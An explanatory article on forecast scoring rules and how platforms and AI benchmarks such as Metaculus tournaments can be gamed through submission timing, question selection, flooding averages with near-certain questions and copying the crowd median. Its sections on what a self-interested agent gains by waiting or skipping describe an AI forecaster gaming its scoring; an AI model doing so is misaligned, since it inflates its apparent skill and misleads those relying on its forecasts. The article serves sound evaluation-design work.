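# Designing forecast scoring rules that AI forecasters cannot game through submission timing

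## Scoring rules and forecasts that change over time

Forecasting platforms ask people, and increasingly AI systems, to put probabilities on future events. Once the outcome is known, the platform grades each probability with a formula called a scoring rule. Statisticians have known since the early 1950s how to write a scoring rule under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting exactly what they believe. That result concerns one forecast on one question. Most platforms keep questions open for weeks or months, let forecasters choose which ones to answer, and let them change their answers at any time, all of which affects the score. Forecasters who always report their true beliefs can therefore still gain points by choosing which questions to answer and when, and an AI forecaster can make such choices on thousands of questions for little money.

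### From opening to resolution

In spring 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus asked whether OpenAI would file the first paperwork for a stock-market listing before March 15. Suppose a platform opens a question like this on January 15 and schedules it to close on March 15, and forecasters can submit probabilities between those dates. After the close, someone checks the record and resolves the question as Yes or No. The check can take a while. Metaculus points out, for example, that US GDP figures for a year usually arrive only in the following March.

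Suppose an AI agent submits 20% on January 20, reads on February 10 that the company has hired bankers, and moves to 35%. The agent's latest submission is its standing forecast, which counts until the agent replaces it, so the 20% counts for the 21 days in between. The agent has had a standing forecast for 54 of the question's 59 days, so its coverage is about 92%.

Metaculus carries each person's forecast forward until that person revises it. The project described in *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), which combined human and machine forecasts, did the same. It also carried forward its own system's last forecast on days when an outage stopped a submission.

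### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule takes a forecast and an outcome and returns a number. One simple rule, which scores a forecast by the probability it gave to what happened, can reward forecasters for misstating their beliefs. Under this rule, a forecast of 80% scores 0.8 if the event occurs. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates the problem with the question of whether a fair die will land on 6. The honest forecast of 1/6, about 17%, scores 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% averages 0.80 and a forecast of 0% averages even more.

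A proper scoring rule removes that temptation because no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, write S(P, Q) for the expected score of a forecaster who reports P while believing Q, with higher scores better. A rule is proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P and Q, and strictly proper if the two are equal only when P = Q, so that every other report does worse. They trace the term to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and the idea at least as far back as Good in 1952.

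For yes-or-no questions the best-known strictly proper rule is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where Yes counts as 1 and No as 0. It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. Let q be the true probability of Yes, p the reported one, and X the outcome. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasting agents, give the short proof that honesty is optimal:

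E[(p − X)²] = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= p² − 2pq + q

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the term (p − q)² depends on the report, and it is zero exactly when p = q. The other term, q(1 − q), is the expected penalty due to uncertainty, which remains even when the forecaster knows and reports q. It is 0.25 when the true probability is 50%, 0.16 at 80% and about 0.01 at 99%. A forecaster can lower it by answering a different question, or by answering the same question on a different day.

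Differences in direction and scale cause confusion when people compare published scores. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that lower scores are better in some of the literature and higher scores are better in the rest. The hybrid forecasting project used a Brier score that runs from 0 to 2. On a yes-or-no question, that version adds the squared error on Yes to the identical squared error on No, so halving it gives the 0 to 1 score.

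### The log score, Baseline and Peer scores

Metaculus builds its scores on another strictly proper rule, the log score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and the maximum is 0. The log score penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Moving from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the forecaster is right and loses 2.3 if wrong. Metaculus preferred it to the Brier score because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%, the ranges that contain many of the consequential events Metaculus wants to forecast.

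Log scores on yes-or-no questions are never positive, which users found unintuitive, so Metaculus rescales them. With p now standing for the probability given to the actual outcome, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the Baseline score for a binary question as

Baseline = 100 × (log₂ p + 1)

A forecast of 50% scores 0 whatever happens, and certainty in the right answer scores 100. Metaculus accepts binary forecasts only between 0.1% and 99.9%, so the worst possible score is −897.

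| Forecast for Yes | Brier if Yes / if No | Log score if Yes / if No | Baseline if Yes / if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 / 0.25 | −0.69 / −0.69 | 0 / 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 / 0.64 | −0.22 / −1.61 | +68 / −132 |
| 99% | 0.0001 / 0.98 | −0.01 / −4.61 | +99 / −564 |

Someone who believes 80% and reports 80% expects a Baseline score of +28. Reporting 90% lowers that to +21, and reporting 99% lowers it to −34. The rescaled score is still proper, because multiplying a score by a positive constant and adding another constant does not change which report has the highest expected score.

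The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and the log scores of the others on the same question. If three forecasters give 80%, 60% and 40% to the outcome that occurs, their Peer scores are +49, +6 and −55, which add up to zero, as Peer scores on a question always do. A forecaster cannot change what the others have submitted, so honest reporting is still the best strategy on a single question. The comparison also corrects for difficulty to some extent, since a hard question lowers everyone's log score.

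### Averaging over the life of a question

A standing forecast can change many times before the question closes, but the platform has to produce one score. It could score only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, which gives a spot score, or average the score over the whole period the question was open, which gives a time-averaged score. Metaculus illustrates the time-averaged score with a question that stays open for five days and resolves Yes, and a forecaster who arrives on the second day.

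| Day | Standing forecast | Baseline score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 |
| 2 | 40% | −32 |
| 3 | 70% | +49 |
| 4 | 70% | +49 |
| 5 | 80% | +68 |
| Average | | +27 |

On Day 4 the forecaster submits nothing, and the 70% forecast from Day 3 scores another +49. The real calculation uses exact timestamps, so a forecast that stands for an hour has 1/24 of the weight of one that stands for a day.

Averaging a proper score over time keeps it proper as long as the platform fixes the weight of each moment in advance. Metaculus suggests thinking of each day, or even each second, as a separate question with its own score. Gneiting and Raftery note that a sum of proper scores is itself proper, so the forecaster does best by keeping their forecast equal to their current belief at every moment.

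On the second day of the example, the forecaster scored −32 but would have scored 0 by not forecasting. Forecasting that day was a mistake only in hindsight. A person who believes 40% and reports 40% expects a Baseline score of about +3, because the score will be −32 if the answer is Yes and +26 if it is No. This is why Metaculus advises forecasters to start as early as possible if they think they can beat 0.

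With the Brier score, however, a blank day should not be entered as 0, because 0 is a perfect score. The same forecaster's Brier scores on Days 2 to 5 are 0.36, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.04, and Day 1 is blank. A platform that averages Brier scores must either leave Day 1 out or fill in a number for it. The hybrid forecasting project filled such days with the median score of the other forecasters in the same experimental group.

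Platforms accept these complications because their readers want an up-to-date probability. Metaculus says it averages scores over time to encourage updating, and acknowledges that someone with excellent judgement who forgets to revise a forecast can get a poor score. Designers of AI benchmarks have started to copy time averaging. *FutureSim* (2026) replays past news to AI agents day by day, lets them revise their forecasts at set intervals, and reports a time-weighted score alongside the ordinary one.

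### Averages and sums over many questions

Ranking forecasters also requires combining their scores on single questions into one overall score. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only if they refer to exactly the same set of situations. Forecasters who choose their own questions almost never meet that condition, and which way of choosing questions improves their rank then depends on whether scores are averaged or summed.

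Ranking forecasters by average score favors those who answer few questions. When Metaculus redesigned its leaderboards, it first tried ranking users by average Peer score. According to Metaculus, the "winners" had answered fewer than five questions and been extremely lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered between 30 and 40. Metaculus settled on adding imaginary questions, each with a score of 0, to bring anyone with fewer than 40 questions up to 40.

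Sempere and Lawsen (2021) prove in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that a forecaster who wants a low average Brier score should skip some questions even when they know the true probability exactly. The best forecast on a fair coin flip has an expected Brier score of 0.25, so answering that question worsens any average below 0.25.

When scores are summed, a skipped question adds nothing, so a forecaster should answer whenever they expect to score above zero. Summing works for Baseline and Peer scores but not for raw Brier scores, where every answer adds a penalty and a forecaster can get the best total by answering nothing.

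Metaculus ranked its spring 2026 bot tournament by the sum of Peer scores. The winner, GreeneiBot2, answered 288 of the 297 scored questions. Two other bots had averages that would have put them in the top five, but Metaculus placed them 21st and 41st because one had answered 137 questions and the other 51. It defended the sum by arguing that those two may have been lucky. That is reasonable, but a sum also favours whoever has time to answer everything. In another contest, an AI system came eighth out of 549 entrants. According to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025), Ben Wilson, a Metaculus engineer, thought the machines had an unfair advantage because that contest rewarded coverage as well as accuracy.

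### What propriety leaves open

Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters maximize their expected score by reporting the probability they believe when they enter a forecast. They can still choose when to answer, which questions to answer and how often to update.

The theorem does not cover these decisions, though it is easy to assume that it does. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that the Brier score, unlike trading profit, cannot be improved through timing. This is true within a round of their benchmark, because all agents must commit to forecasts on the same markets before the same deadline. On a platform with open-ended submission, the time of submission changes even an honest forecaster's expected Brier score, because q(1 − q) usually shrinks as news comes in.

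Under a time-averaged score, how often to update is mostly a matter of diligence. A stale forecast loses points whenever the forecaster's belief has moved, and resubmitting an unchanged number does nothing. Other payment schemes reward each revision, which gives forecasters an incentive to optimise the number of revisions. *FutureSim* tells its agents in the prompt to revise a prediction only when they find specific new evidence.

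Human forecasters have always had these freedoms, but their attention is limited, and few will check 300 questions a day to time their forecasts better. AI agents are much less constrained. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* (2026) counts 3,290,907 market records on Polymarket, a large prediction market, up to September 1, 2026. Only some of those markets were open at any one time, but there are still an enormous number of questions to choose from. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes AI systems betting on hundreds of markets a week, and reports that one thoroughly researched forecast took five minutes and cost $8.

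Tournament bots are cheaper. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) puts spending at about $1.40 per question among the top 15 prize winners in a fall 2025 tournament, compared with $0.50 in the bottom half. At $1.40 per question, making a new forecast on all 297 questions in the spring tournament would cost roughly $416. An agent that waits to submit a finished forecast until a better moment pays almost nothing extra.

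A sensible test, then, is that a scoring rule fails if two equally honest forecasters with the same information get different scores only because one timed its submissions to suit the rule. In the five-day question, suppose the platform averages only over days with a standing forecast. The original forecaster now gets +34. A twin who read the same news and held the same beliefs, but posted nothing until the 80% on Day 5, gets +68. Each day's expected score, calculated from that day's belief, averages +14 for the original forecaster and +28 for the twin, so the outcome did not create the gap, and the rule fails the test.

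Metaculus's actual method counts days without a forecast as 0, so the twin gets +14 and the original forecaster keeps +27. Their scores still differ, but here the twin loses points for withholding forecasts that readers could have used, and a platform that wants current probabilities has good reason to penalize that.

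## Why waiting and picking easy questions improve an honest score

An honest forecaster who assigns probability p to an event expects a Brier score of p(1 − p). Waiting usually lowers that score, and so does choosing questions where p is already close to 0% or 100%.

### What a forecaster gains by waiting

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50% chance today and knows that a court ruling tomorrow will move that belief to either 80% or 20%. The two moves must be equally likely. If the forecaster thought the ruling would probably push the belief up to 80%, they would already have reason to believe more than 50%. The same reasoning applies to any belief and any news. Today's belief equals the average of the beliefs the forecaster might hold tomorrow, each weighted by its probability. If pₜ is the belief on day t, then

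pₜ = E[pₜ₊₁]

Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. The forecaster can often predict that the next piece of news will move the belief, but not in which direction.

Under the Brier score, movement in either direction helps on average. The graph of p(1 − p) is an arch with its peak at 50% (it is concave), so averaging its height over several possible beliefs gives less than its height at the average belief. A forecaster who answers before the ruling expects 0.25, and one who answers afterwards expects 0.16 whichever way the court rules. In general,

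E[pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)] = pₜ(1 − pₜ) − E[(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)²]

The last term is the average squared change in belief, here 0.3² = 0.09, and it equals the forecaster's expected gain from waiting a day. Since a square cannot be negative, waiting never worsens the expected score, and it improves the expected score whenever news might change the forecaster's belief.

These daily gains add up, so the total squared movement a forecaster should expect over a question's life equals the total expected fall in p(1 − p). *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) describes how Augenblick and Rabin (2021) used this equality to test real forecasters. They applied it to the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast geopolitical events for a tournament backed by US intelligence, and found that most forecasters revised their forecasts more than their starting probabilities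 justified. These forecasters would gain less from waiting than the size of their revisions suggests, because some of those revisions are overreactions.

The mathematics assumes that forecasters handle news sensibly. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025) note in *Individual foresight* that extra information can overload people or draw their attention to noise. But they also cite evidence that forecasts usually become more accurate over time, so most people probably do gain from waiting on most questions.

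### A ten-day question

Suppose a question stays open for ten days. For the first five days nothing happens, and a well-informed forecaster puts the probability at 50%. News on Day 6 moves that probability to 80% or 20%, and on Day 10 the answer becomes almost certain.

| Days | Belief | Expected Brier score | Expected Baseline score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 6–9 | 80% or 20% | 0.16 | +28 |
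| 10 | 99% or 1% | 0.01 | +92 |

Two forecasters read the same news and hold the same beliefs throughout. One submits an honest forecast every day, and the other submits only on Day 10. The platform averages each forecaster's Brier score over the days on which they had a standing forecast. The daily forecaster expects

(5 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.16 + 0.0099) / 10 = 0.190

and the latecomer expects 0.010. Someone who starts on Day 6 falls in between, at 0.130.

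As with the twin in the five-day question, the gap arises because the platform scores the daily forecaster on nine harder days that it leaves out of the latecomer's score. The latecomer gets the better score whenever the Day 10 forecast favors the correct outcome, which happens 99% of the time.

A contest that allows only one forecast per question, with no revisions, also rewards delay. Waiting from Day 1 to Day 10 improves a forecaster's expected score from 0.25 to 0.01. The later forecast really is better informed in this case, but it comes too late for a reader who needs a probability on Day 1.

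Much of the research on human forecasters used an average that favours late submissions. Schuler and colleagues' 2025 paper lists 22 studies of forecasting skill, 19 of which used a Brier score that starts counting at each forecaster's first submission. That score also helped identify the "superforecasters", the top 2% of participants. *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts* (Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann, 2020) gives an example in which two people forecast 75% for an event that then happens. One submits two days ahead and the other one day ahead, and both score 0.0625. The first person gets no credit for the extra day, even though there was no news in between. If there had been news, the second person could have used it and would have expected a better score.

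### Why another proper rule does not help

A platform probably can't solve the problem by replacing the Brier score with another proper rule. The Baseline score in the table rises from 0 to +28 to +92 as the answer becomes clearer, and the same thing happens under every proper rule.

Take any proper rule with higher scores better, and let G(q) be the expected score of a forecaster who believes q and reports q. For one fixed report, say 70%, the expected score is q times the score if Yes plus (1 − q) times the score if No. Plotted against q, that is a straight line. Every possible report has its own line, and because the rule is proper, the honest report's line is the highest one at q. G therefore traces the upper edge of a bundle of straight lines, which can bend upwards but never downwards. In mathematical terms G is convex. For a convex function the average over tomorrow's possible beliefs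 is at least the value at today's belief, so

E[G(pₜ₊₁)] ≥ G(pₜ)

Waiting can't lower an honest forecaster's expected score. A forecaster who waits can ignore the news and submit yesterday's number, which has the same expected score as it had yesterday. Submitting the updated belief gives an expected score at least as high.

The only way to remove the gain is to make G a straight line, so that its average over tomorrow's beliefs equals its value today. But if G were straight between two beliefs, a forecaster could hold one and report the other without lowering their expected score, and the rule would no longer be strictly proper. Any rule that makes honest reporting strictly best therefore also rewards waiting for news. A platform has to deal with waiting outside the rule itself, for example by penalizing forecasters for the days they miss or by fixing when everyone answers.

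### Skipping the hard questions

A forecaster can get a low average Brier score by picking easy questions, without waiting for hard ones to become easy. *Can you cheat the Brier score?* (2018) compares predicting whether a plane will crash with predicting whether it will arrive late. Anyone can get an excellent score on the crash question, because planes almost never crash.

Sempere and Lawsen work out which questions such a forecaster should skip. Suppose the forecaster's average score so far is p(1 − p), with p below 50%. The forecaster should then skip any question whose true probability q lies between p and 1 − p, because its expected score, q(1 − q), is worse than that average.

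Their second theorem shows that if a forecaster's average score so far is b², with b below 50%, any forecast between b and 1 − b makes the average worse whatever happens. For instance, the best score a 40% forecast can get is 0.16, if the event does not occur, so it worsens any average that was better than 0.16.

| Average Brier score so far | Honest forecasts that worsen it on average | Forecasts that worsen it whatever happens |
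|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | between 20% and 80% | between 40% and 60% |
| 0.09 | between 10% and 90% | between 30% and 70% |
| 0.0475 | between 5% and 95% | between 22% and 78% |

This advice gets stricter as a forecaster follows it. Starting from an average of 0.16, they answer only questions outside the 20% to 80% range, which lowers their average and so rules out more questions. Without a minimum number of answers, the best expected average comes from answering only the most certain question on the platform. If there is a minimum, the forecaster does best by meeting it with the most certain questions available.

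Scoring forecasters against the crowd still rewards them for skipping questions, though not the same ones. Sempere and Lawsen's third theorem covers the relative Brier score, which is the forecaster's score minus the crowd's. Someone who wants a low average should answer only where they expect to beat the crowd by more than they usually do. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows the event won't happen. Forecasting 0% would beat the crowd's score by only 0.05² = 0.0025. That is far less than a good forecaster's average lead, so answering would worsen their average.

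### Flooding an average with easy answers

A forecaster who has already answered hard questions can dilute them. Suppose an AI agent has answered 50 difficult questions with an average Brier score of 0.20. It then finds 200 questions on which it honestly believes 99% or 1%, such as whether a head of government in good health and without serious rivals will still be in office next Friday. Each has an expected score of 0.0099, so the new average is

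(50 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.0099) / 250 = 0.048

The agent will probably be wrong on two of the 200, and the calculation includes a penalty of 0.98 for each. Its forecasts on the 50 difficult questions are no better than before.

An agent can change a ranking with much less flooding. Suppose a rival answers the same 50 difficult questions and no others, averaging 0.15. The agent needs only 18 near-certain answers to overtake this better forecaster, and 56 to halve its own average. Near-certain questions also need hardly any research.

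Submitting late, when the outcome is nearly certain, works just as well as picking easy questions. If the platform counts each question once, no matter how briefly the forecast stood, the agent can skip questions while they are hard and answer them on the last day, when they have become easy.

### Sums reward volume

Adding up scores such as Baseline removes the reason to skip questions. Sempere and Lawsen note that their third theorem does not apply if a platform ranks people by the sum of their relative Brier scores, as CSET-Foretell did.

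Summing scores instead favors easy questions. An honest 99% forecast has an expected Baseline score of about +92, while an honest 80% forecast has one of +28. If the platform ignores how long each forecast stood, 16 forecasts at 99% have a higher expected total than 50 at 80%. The table shows a forecaster's expected score from 50 of the harder questions, 200 of the easier ones, or both.

| Questions answered | Average Brier score | Total Baseline score |
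|---|---|---|
| 50 at 80% | 0.160 | +1,400 |
| 200 at 99% | 0.010 | +18,400 |
| All 250 | 0.040 | +19,800 |

A forecaster ranked by average score does best by answering only the 200 easy questions. Ranking by total score gives it a reason to answer the 50 hard ones too, but they contribute only 7% of the points, so its rank still depends mostly on the easy questions.

Metaculus accounts for duration by counting blank days as 0, so a forecaster who enters the ten-day question on the last day expects about 9 points instead of 92. But anyone who immediately answers a question that is nearly certain from the day it opens still scores close to +92.

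Metaculus used a different points system in 2021, and Sempere and Lawsen thought it rewarded volume too much. Forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong. One of the two, a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the community's median on every question. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community forecast. They saw some benefit in the incentive, since newcomers who start from the median and adjust it slightly get a lot of practice and may improve the crowd's forecast. This defence doesn't cover an agent that submits the median 1,000 times, because it adds no information to that forecast.

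### What people chose in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project let its volunteers skip questions and gave them a reason to. *An IRT forecasting model* (Bo, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the organisers explained the Brier score to participants and told them to minimise their average score across the events they chose to forecast. Over the first three years, participants answered about 55 questions a year on average, and almost 66% of the possible forecaster-question pairs had no forecast.

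Bo and colleagues say one can "safely assume" that people picked questions strategically, favouring subjects they knew and events that looked easy. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, studied which questions people chose and found that good forecasters tended to select more questions than bad ones. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best records came mainly from skipping questions. It doesn't rule out strategic selection, however, because someone can answer many questions and still avoid those with nearly even odds.

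Merkle and colleagues concluded that a person's choice of questions gives information about their ability beyond what their forecasts provide. This makes sense for human volunteers, because someone who takes on many questions is probably interested and diligent. But the number of questions an AI agent answers mostly reflects its operator's budget and instructions, so a model fitted to people could easily overestimate the skill of an agent that answers many questions.

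Both teams used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items together. It lets researchers compare forecasters who answered different questions, as long as their choices overlap enough. An earlier model by Merkle and co-authors, which Bo and colleagues describe, also accounts for timing. In this model, each question's easiness shifts gradually from one level when its resolution is far off to another on the day it resolves. The model adjusts for how easy the question was at the time of each forecast, so a correct forecast on the last day is weaker evidence of skill than the same forecast a month earlier.

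These models need a lot of data. Bo and colleagues first fitted theirs to 241 unusually committed forecasters, who had left only 8% of answers missing across 157 questions, to avoid complications from the gaps. The approach looks promising for analysing results after a tournament, but because selection matters least in a group like that, the test provides little evidence of how the approach would handle an agent that chose its questions to look skilled.

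### When choosing questions is useful

There is a good argument for letting forecasters choose their questions. Someone who knows a lot about Turkish politics and nothing about semiconductors should probably forecast Turkish politics. Sempere and Lawsen acknowledge that skipping questions may lead people to spend their attention where it does the most good, and they cite the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to focus on questions where hard work is likely to help.

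Experiments on crowds support this. *Making a Wiser Crowd* (2018) reports that crowds were more accurate when people volunteered answers than when they were forced to answer. Its argument depends on people correctly judging what they know. Bennett (2020), in *Metacognitively Wise Crowds*, tested this ability by mixing six questions with no correct answer into a set of 94 general knowledge questions. When people could skip questions, how often they skipped the impossible ones predicted their contribution to the crowd better than their own accuracy did.

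So choice helps when people pick the questions on which they know more than others, but an average Brier score gives them a reason to pick the ones on which everyone is already sure. Suppose a forecaster correctly gives an event a 60% chance while the crowd gives it 40%. The forecaster's answer is a valuable correction, with an expected score 0.04 better than the crowd's. But its expected Brier score is 0.24, so it would worsen the record of anyone averaging less than that. If the forecaster and the crowd both say 99% on another question, the forecaster's answer adds nothing, yet it improves almost any record.

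The argument for letting forecasters choose their questions also assumes that attention is scarce. A person who skips one question has more time for another. An agent that can research every question gains no useful time by skipping one, and the platform loses a forecast. The argument is therefore strongest for human experts whose forecasts are combined into a crowd forecast, and weakest for AI agents competing on a leaderboard.

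Even human forecasters can leave some questions with few answers when they choose freely. In Bennett's experiments, participants who chose their own questions tended to pick the same ones. Bennett also describes a geopolitical tournament that let forecasters choose freely for seven weeks. From the eighth week, they could make new forecasts only on the ten least popular questions, though they could still update earlier forecasts.

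### Giving everyone the same questions

The simplest way to stop forecasters from improving their scores through question choice is to require an answer to every question, which Sempere and Lawsen list among their solutions. This is a lot of work for volunteers, but it suits AI benchmarks, where the organiser picks the questions and each additional answer takes little extra effort. Forecasters then can't skip questions with near-even odds or add 200 easy ones of their own.

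The organiser can still distort scores when choosing the question set. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that biased question sets, as well as deliberate gaming, can make benchmark results a poor guide to real forecasting ability. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models forecast events in simulated worlds, shows how a well-meant choice can penalise good forecasters. Suppose the events in these worlds have an average probability of 10%, and forecasters know only this. Their best forecast is 10% every time. The organiser then decides the set is too easy and, without telling the forecasters, picks worlds so that the events' true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100%.

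After this selection, forecasters who say 10% have an expected Brier score 0.243 worse than that of someone who knew each true probability. An ignorant forecaster who always says 50% is only 0.083 worse. In general, informed forecasters who say m, the average probability before selection, score worse by 1/12 + (m − ½)², so they do worse than the constant 50% unless m is 50%. This happens because the questions were selected on the quantity forecasters are trying to estimate. Selecting on something they can see, such as a question's type or how far ahead its outcome is, does not cause this problem. An organiser who wants fewer easy questions should therefore filter on information in the question.

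Requiring every agent to answer the same questions does not prevent waiting, however, because an agent can still withhold its answer to the ten-day question until Day 10.

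## Charging forecasters for missing days and weighting days

An agent that withholds its answer to the ten-day question until Day 10 leaves nine days blank. Whether waiting improves its average score depends on the score the platform gives it for those days and on how heavily each day counts.

### What a blank day is worth

Suppose a question is open for T days and ends in outcome X. On some days the forecaster has a standing forecast pₜ, and on the others the platform fills in a score aₜ. The time-averaged Brier score is then

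(1/T) × [sum of (pₜ − X)² over days with a forecast + sum of aₜ over blank days]

An honest forecaster expects a penalty of pₜ(1 − pₜ) on a day with a forecast. It therefore has an incentive to stay out until that penalty is lower than the expected aₜ, and then enter.

If a platform ignores blank days, the effect is the same as filling them with the forecaster's own average score, so the forecaster who enters on Day 10 gets the Day 10 score for all ten days. The table lists the alternatives and the best time for a self-interested agent to enter under each.

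| Treatment of blank days | What a blank day scores | When to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | The forecaster's own average on other days | When the answer is almost known |
| Fill in the group's average | Average Brier score of those forecasting that day | When the agent expects to beat them |
| Fill in a 50% forecast | 0.25 | As soon as its belief leaves 50% |
| Fill in the worst score | 1 | At once, with a placeholder if necessary |
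| Zero on the Baseline scale | The log score of a 50% forecast | As soon as its belief leaves 50% |
| Zero on the Peer scale | The others' average log score | When the agent expects to beat them |
| Multiply by coverage | A smaller share of the prize | At once, copying the crowd if necessary |

### Filling in the group's average

Schuler and colleagues list 22 studies of forecasting skill. Three of them did not ignore blank days, and those three used the mean daily Brier score, which sets aₜ to the average of (pₙₜ − X)² over every forecaster n with a standing forecast on day t.

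This removes most of the latecomer's advantage. Suppose all the other forecasters hold the beliefs in the ten-day example and post them every day. The latecomer now expects 0.190, the same as a daily forecaster, instead of 0.010.

But a tie is still generous to someone who did nothing for nine days. When news arrives on Day 6, the others update and their expected score improves from 0.25 to 0.16. The latecomer's filled-in score improves with it, even if the latecomer never reads the news. A forecaster who posts 50% on Day 1 and then forgets about the question until Day 10 expects 0.226, which is worse than what the latecomer expects for not forecasting at all until Day 10.

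Schuler and colleagues therefore object that this method still encourages people to delay until they think they know more than the average forecaster. An AI agent also avoids a day of research for every day it is absent. If an agent would have scored 0.03 better than the group on each of the nine days, waiting makes its overall score 0.027 worse, but an average agent loses nothing. If every agent reasons this way, nobody forecasts on Day 1 and there is no average to fill in.

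An agent that can see the others' forecasts can score slightly better by posting their average than by skipping the day, even though the average gives readers no new information. Sempere and Lawsen prove that the average forecast scores at least as well as the forecasters do on average.

### Filling in a 50% forecast

The ignorance-prior Brier score fills every blank day with 0.25, the score of a 50% forecast. The filled-in score no longer improves when other people learn something. The expected cost of missing a day is

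0.25 − pₜ(1 − pₜ) = (pₜ − ½)²

so it grows as the forecaster's belief moves away from 50%. In the ten-day question, missing any of Days 1 to 5 costs nothing and missing any of Days 6 to 9 costs 0.09. The daily forecaster still expects 0.190, while the Day 10 latecomer now expects 0.226. Someone who starts on Day 6 also gets 0.190, because they had nothing to report before then.

The penalty must cover questions that an agent skips entirely, or the agent can answer only the easy ones. CrunchDAO's *Numinous*, a 2026 contest in which AI agents forecast events from Polymarket, assigns a score of 0.25 to a missing or invalid prediction. Skipping a question with a 50% probability therefore scores the same as answering it, and skipping any other question worsens a well-calibrated agent's average score.

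An agent with poorly calibrated probabilities may still do better by not forecasting. Suppose it reports 90% for events that happen 60% of the time. Its expected Brier score is 0.3² + 0.24 = 0.33, worse than the 0.25 it would get for not forecasting. *FutureSim* found this problem in practice. Its agents write their own lists of possible answers to each question, and its score gives 0 for no forecast, 1 for certainty in the right answer and −1 for certainty in a wrong one. An agent that reports well-calibrated probabilities has an expected score of at least 0, yet every model except GPT-5.5 started the three-month simulation below 0. The time-weighted version counts each day's score, so these early forecasts lowered their totals. They could have avoided this by waiting, but lowering their probabilities would have been better for them and for anyone using their forecasts.

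Filling in 50% for missing days also undervalues an honest forecast of 50%. If the crowd forecasts 20% and a well-informed agent forecasts 50%, the agent's correction is useful, but it scores 0.25, the same as if it had submitted nothing. Filling in the crowd's average handles this case better. If the agent is right, the crowd's forecast has an expected score of 0.34, so the agent improves its expected score by 0.09 by submitting.

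### Charging more than 0.25

A larger penalty for missing days might bring in forecasts sooner. Infinite Games, a contest that paid AI forecasters in cryptocurrency, divided each question into short intervals and gave the worst possible score for any interval without a prediction. On the Brier scale, this rule would give a blank day a score of 1.

Any agent can submit 50% without doing research and score 0.25 whatever happens. An agent facing a charge of 1 for each missing day should therefore submit a 50% placeholder immediately and still wait for news. The higher charge produces fuller records, but it gives readers no more information than a charge of 0.25 would. It also punishes agents whose servers fail and makes it harder to tell which forecasts reflect actual work.

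### Zero on the Baseline and Peer scales

Metaculus gives blank days a 0 on the Baseline scale, which has the same effect as the 50% fill-in because a 50% forecast also scores 0. In the ten-day question, the daily forecaster's expected score is about +20 and the latecomer's is about +9.

On the Peer scale, 0 means matching the others' average log score, so scoring a missing day as 0 has the same effect as filling it in with the group's average score. A strong forecaster gives up points by skipping a day, an average one gives up nothing, and a weak one gains.

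Metaculus nevertheless chose Peer scores for its tournaments, partly because Baseline scores award so many points for easy questions. In *New Tournament Scoring*, a post explaining the decision, Sylvain imagines a forecaster who has averaged +40 Baseline and +20 Peer over 30 questions. Metaculus then adds five questions like "Will the sun rise tomorrow?", on which everyone predicts 99.9%. The forecaster's Baseline total rises from 1,200 to 1,700, while the Peer total stays at 600. Under Baseline scoring, anyone who skipped those five questions would fall 500 points behind for no good reason.

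*FutureSim* treats absence differently when several agents compete. By its formula, an absent agent has a skill score of 0, from which the benchmark subtracts the average skill score of the agents that are forecasting. If that average is above 0, the absent agent's score is negative. Because the benchmark subtracts the others' average whether or not an agent forecasts, the agent should enter whenever it expects a skill score above 0, even if the others are better.

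### Multiplying by coverage

Until March 2024, Metaculus divided tournament prizes in proportion to a number it called the Take:

Take = e^Score × Coverage

Here Score is the sum of a forecaster's Relative scores, which compare their forecasts with the median of the others, and Coverage is their average coverage over all questions in the tournament. Copying the median gives a Relative score of 0 but still builds coverage. Raising coverage from 50% to 100% doubles the Take, the same effect as adding 0.69 to the Score. Sylvain treats +0.025 per question as a good forecaster's score, so the extra coverage is worth about 28 questions of good forecasting. An agent maximizing its Take should therefore forecast every question immediately, even if it has nothing to add.

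Metaculus limited copying by hiding the Community Prediction, its crowd forecast, at the start of many questions. It could also make this hidden period count for 50% or 100% of a question's coverage. With a 50% weight, forecasters who arrived after the hidden period could reach at most 50% coverage.

Under the old formula, better forecasters lost a larger share of their Take by joining late. If joining halfway through halves both Score and Coverage, a forecaster whose full Score would have been S keeps a fraction 0.5 × e^(−S/2) of their Take. This is 39% for S = 0.5, which matches the figure Sylvain gives for a good forecaster, but only 18% for S = 2. Metaculus now makes prizes proportional to the square of the total Peer score, so joining halfway leaves everyone with 25% and joining a tenth of the way through leaves 81%. Most people now lose a larger share by joining late, but the share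 no longer depends on skill.

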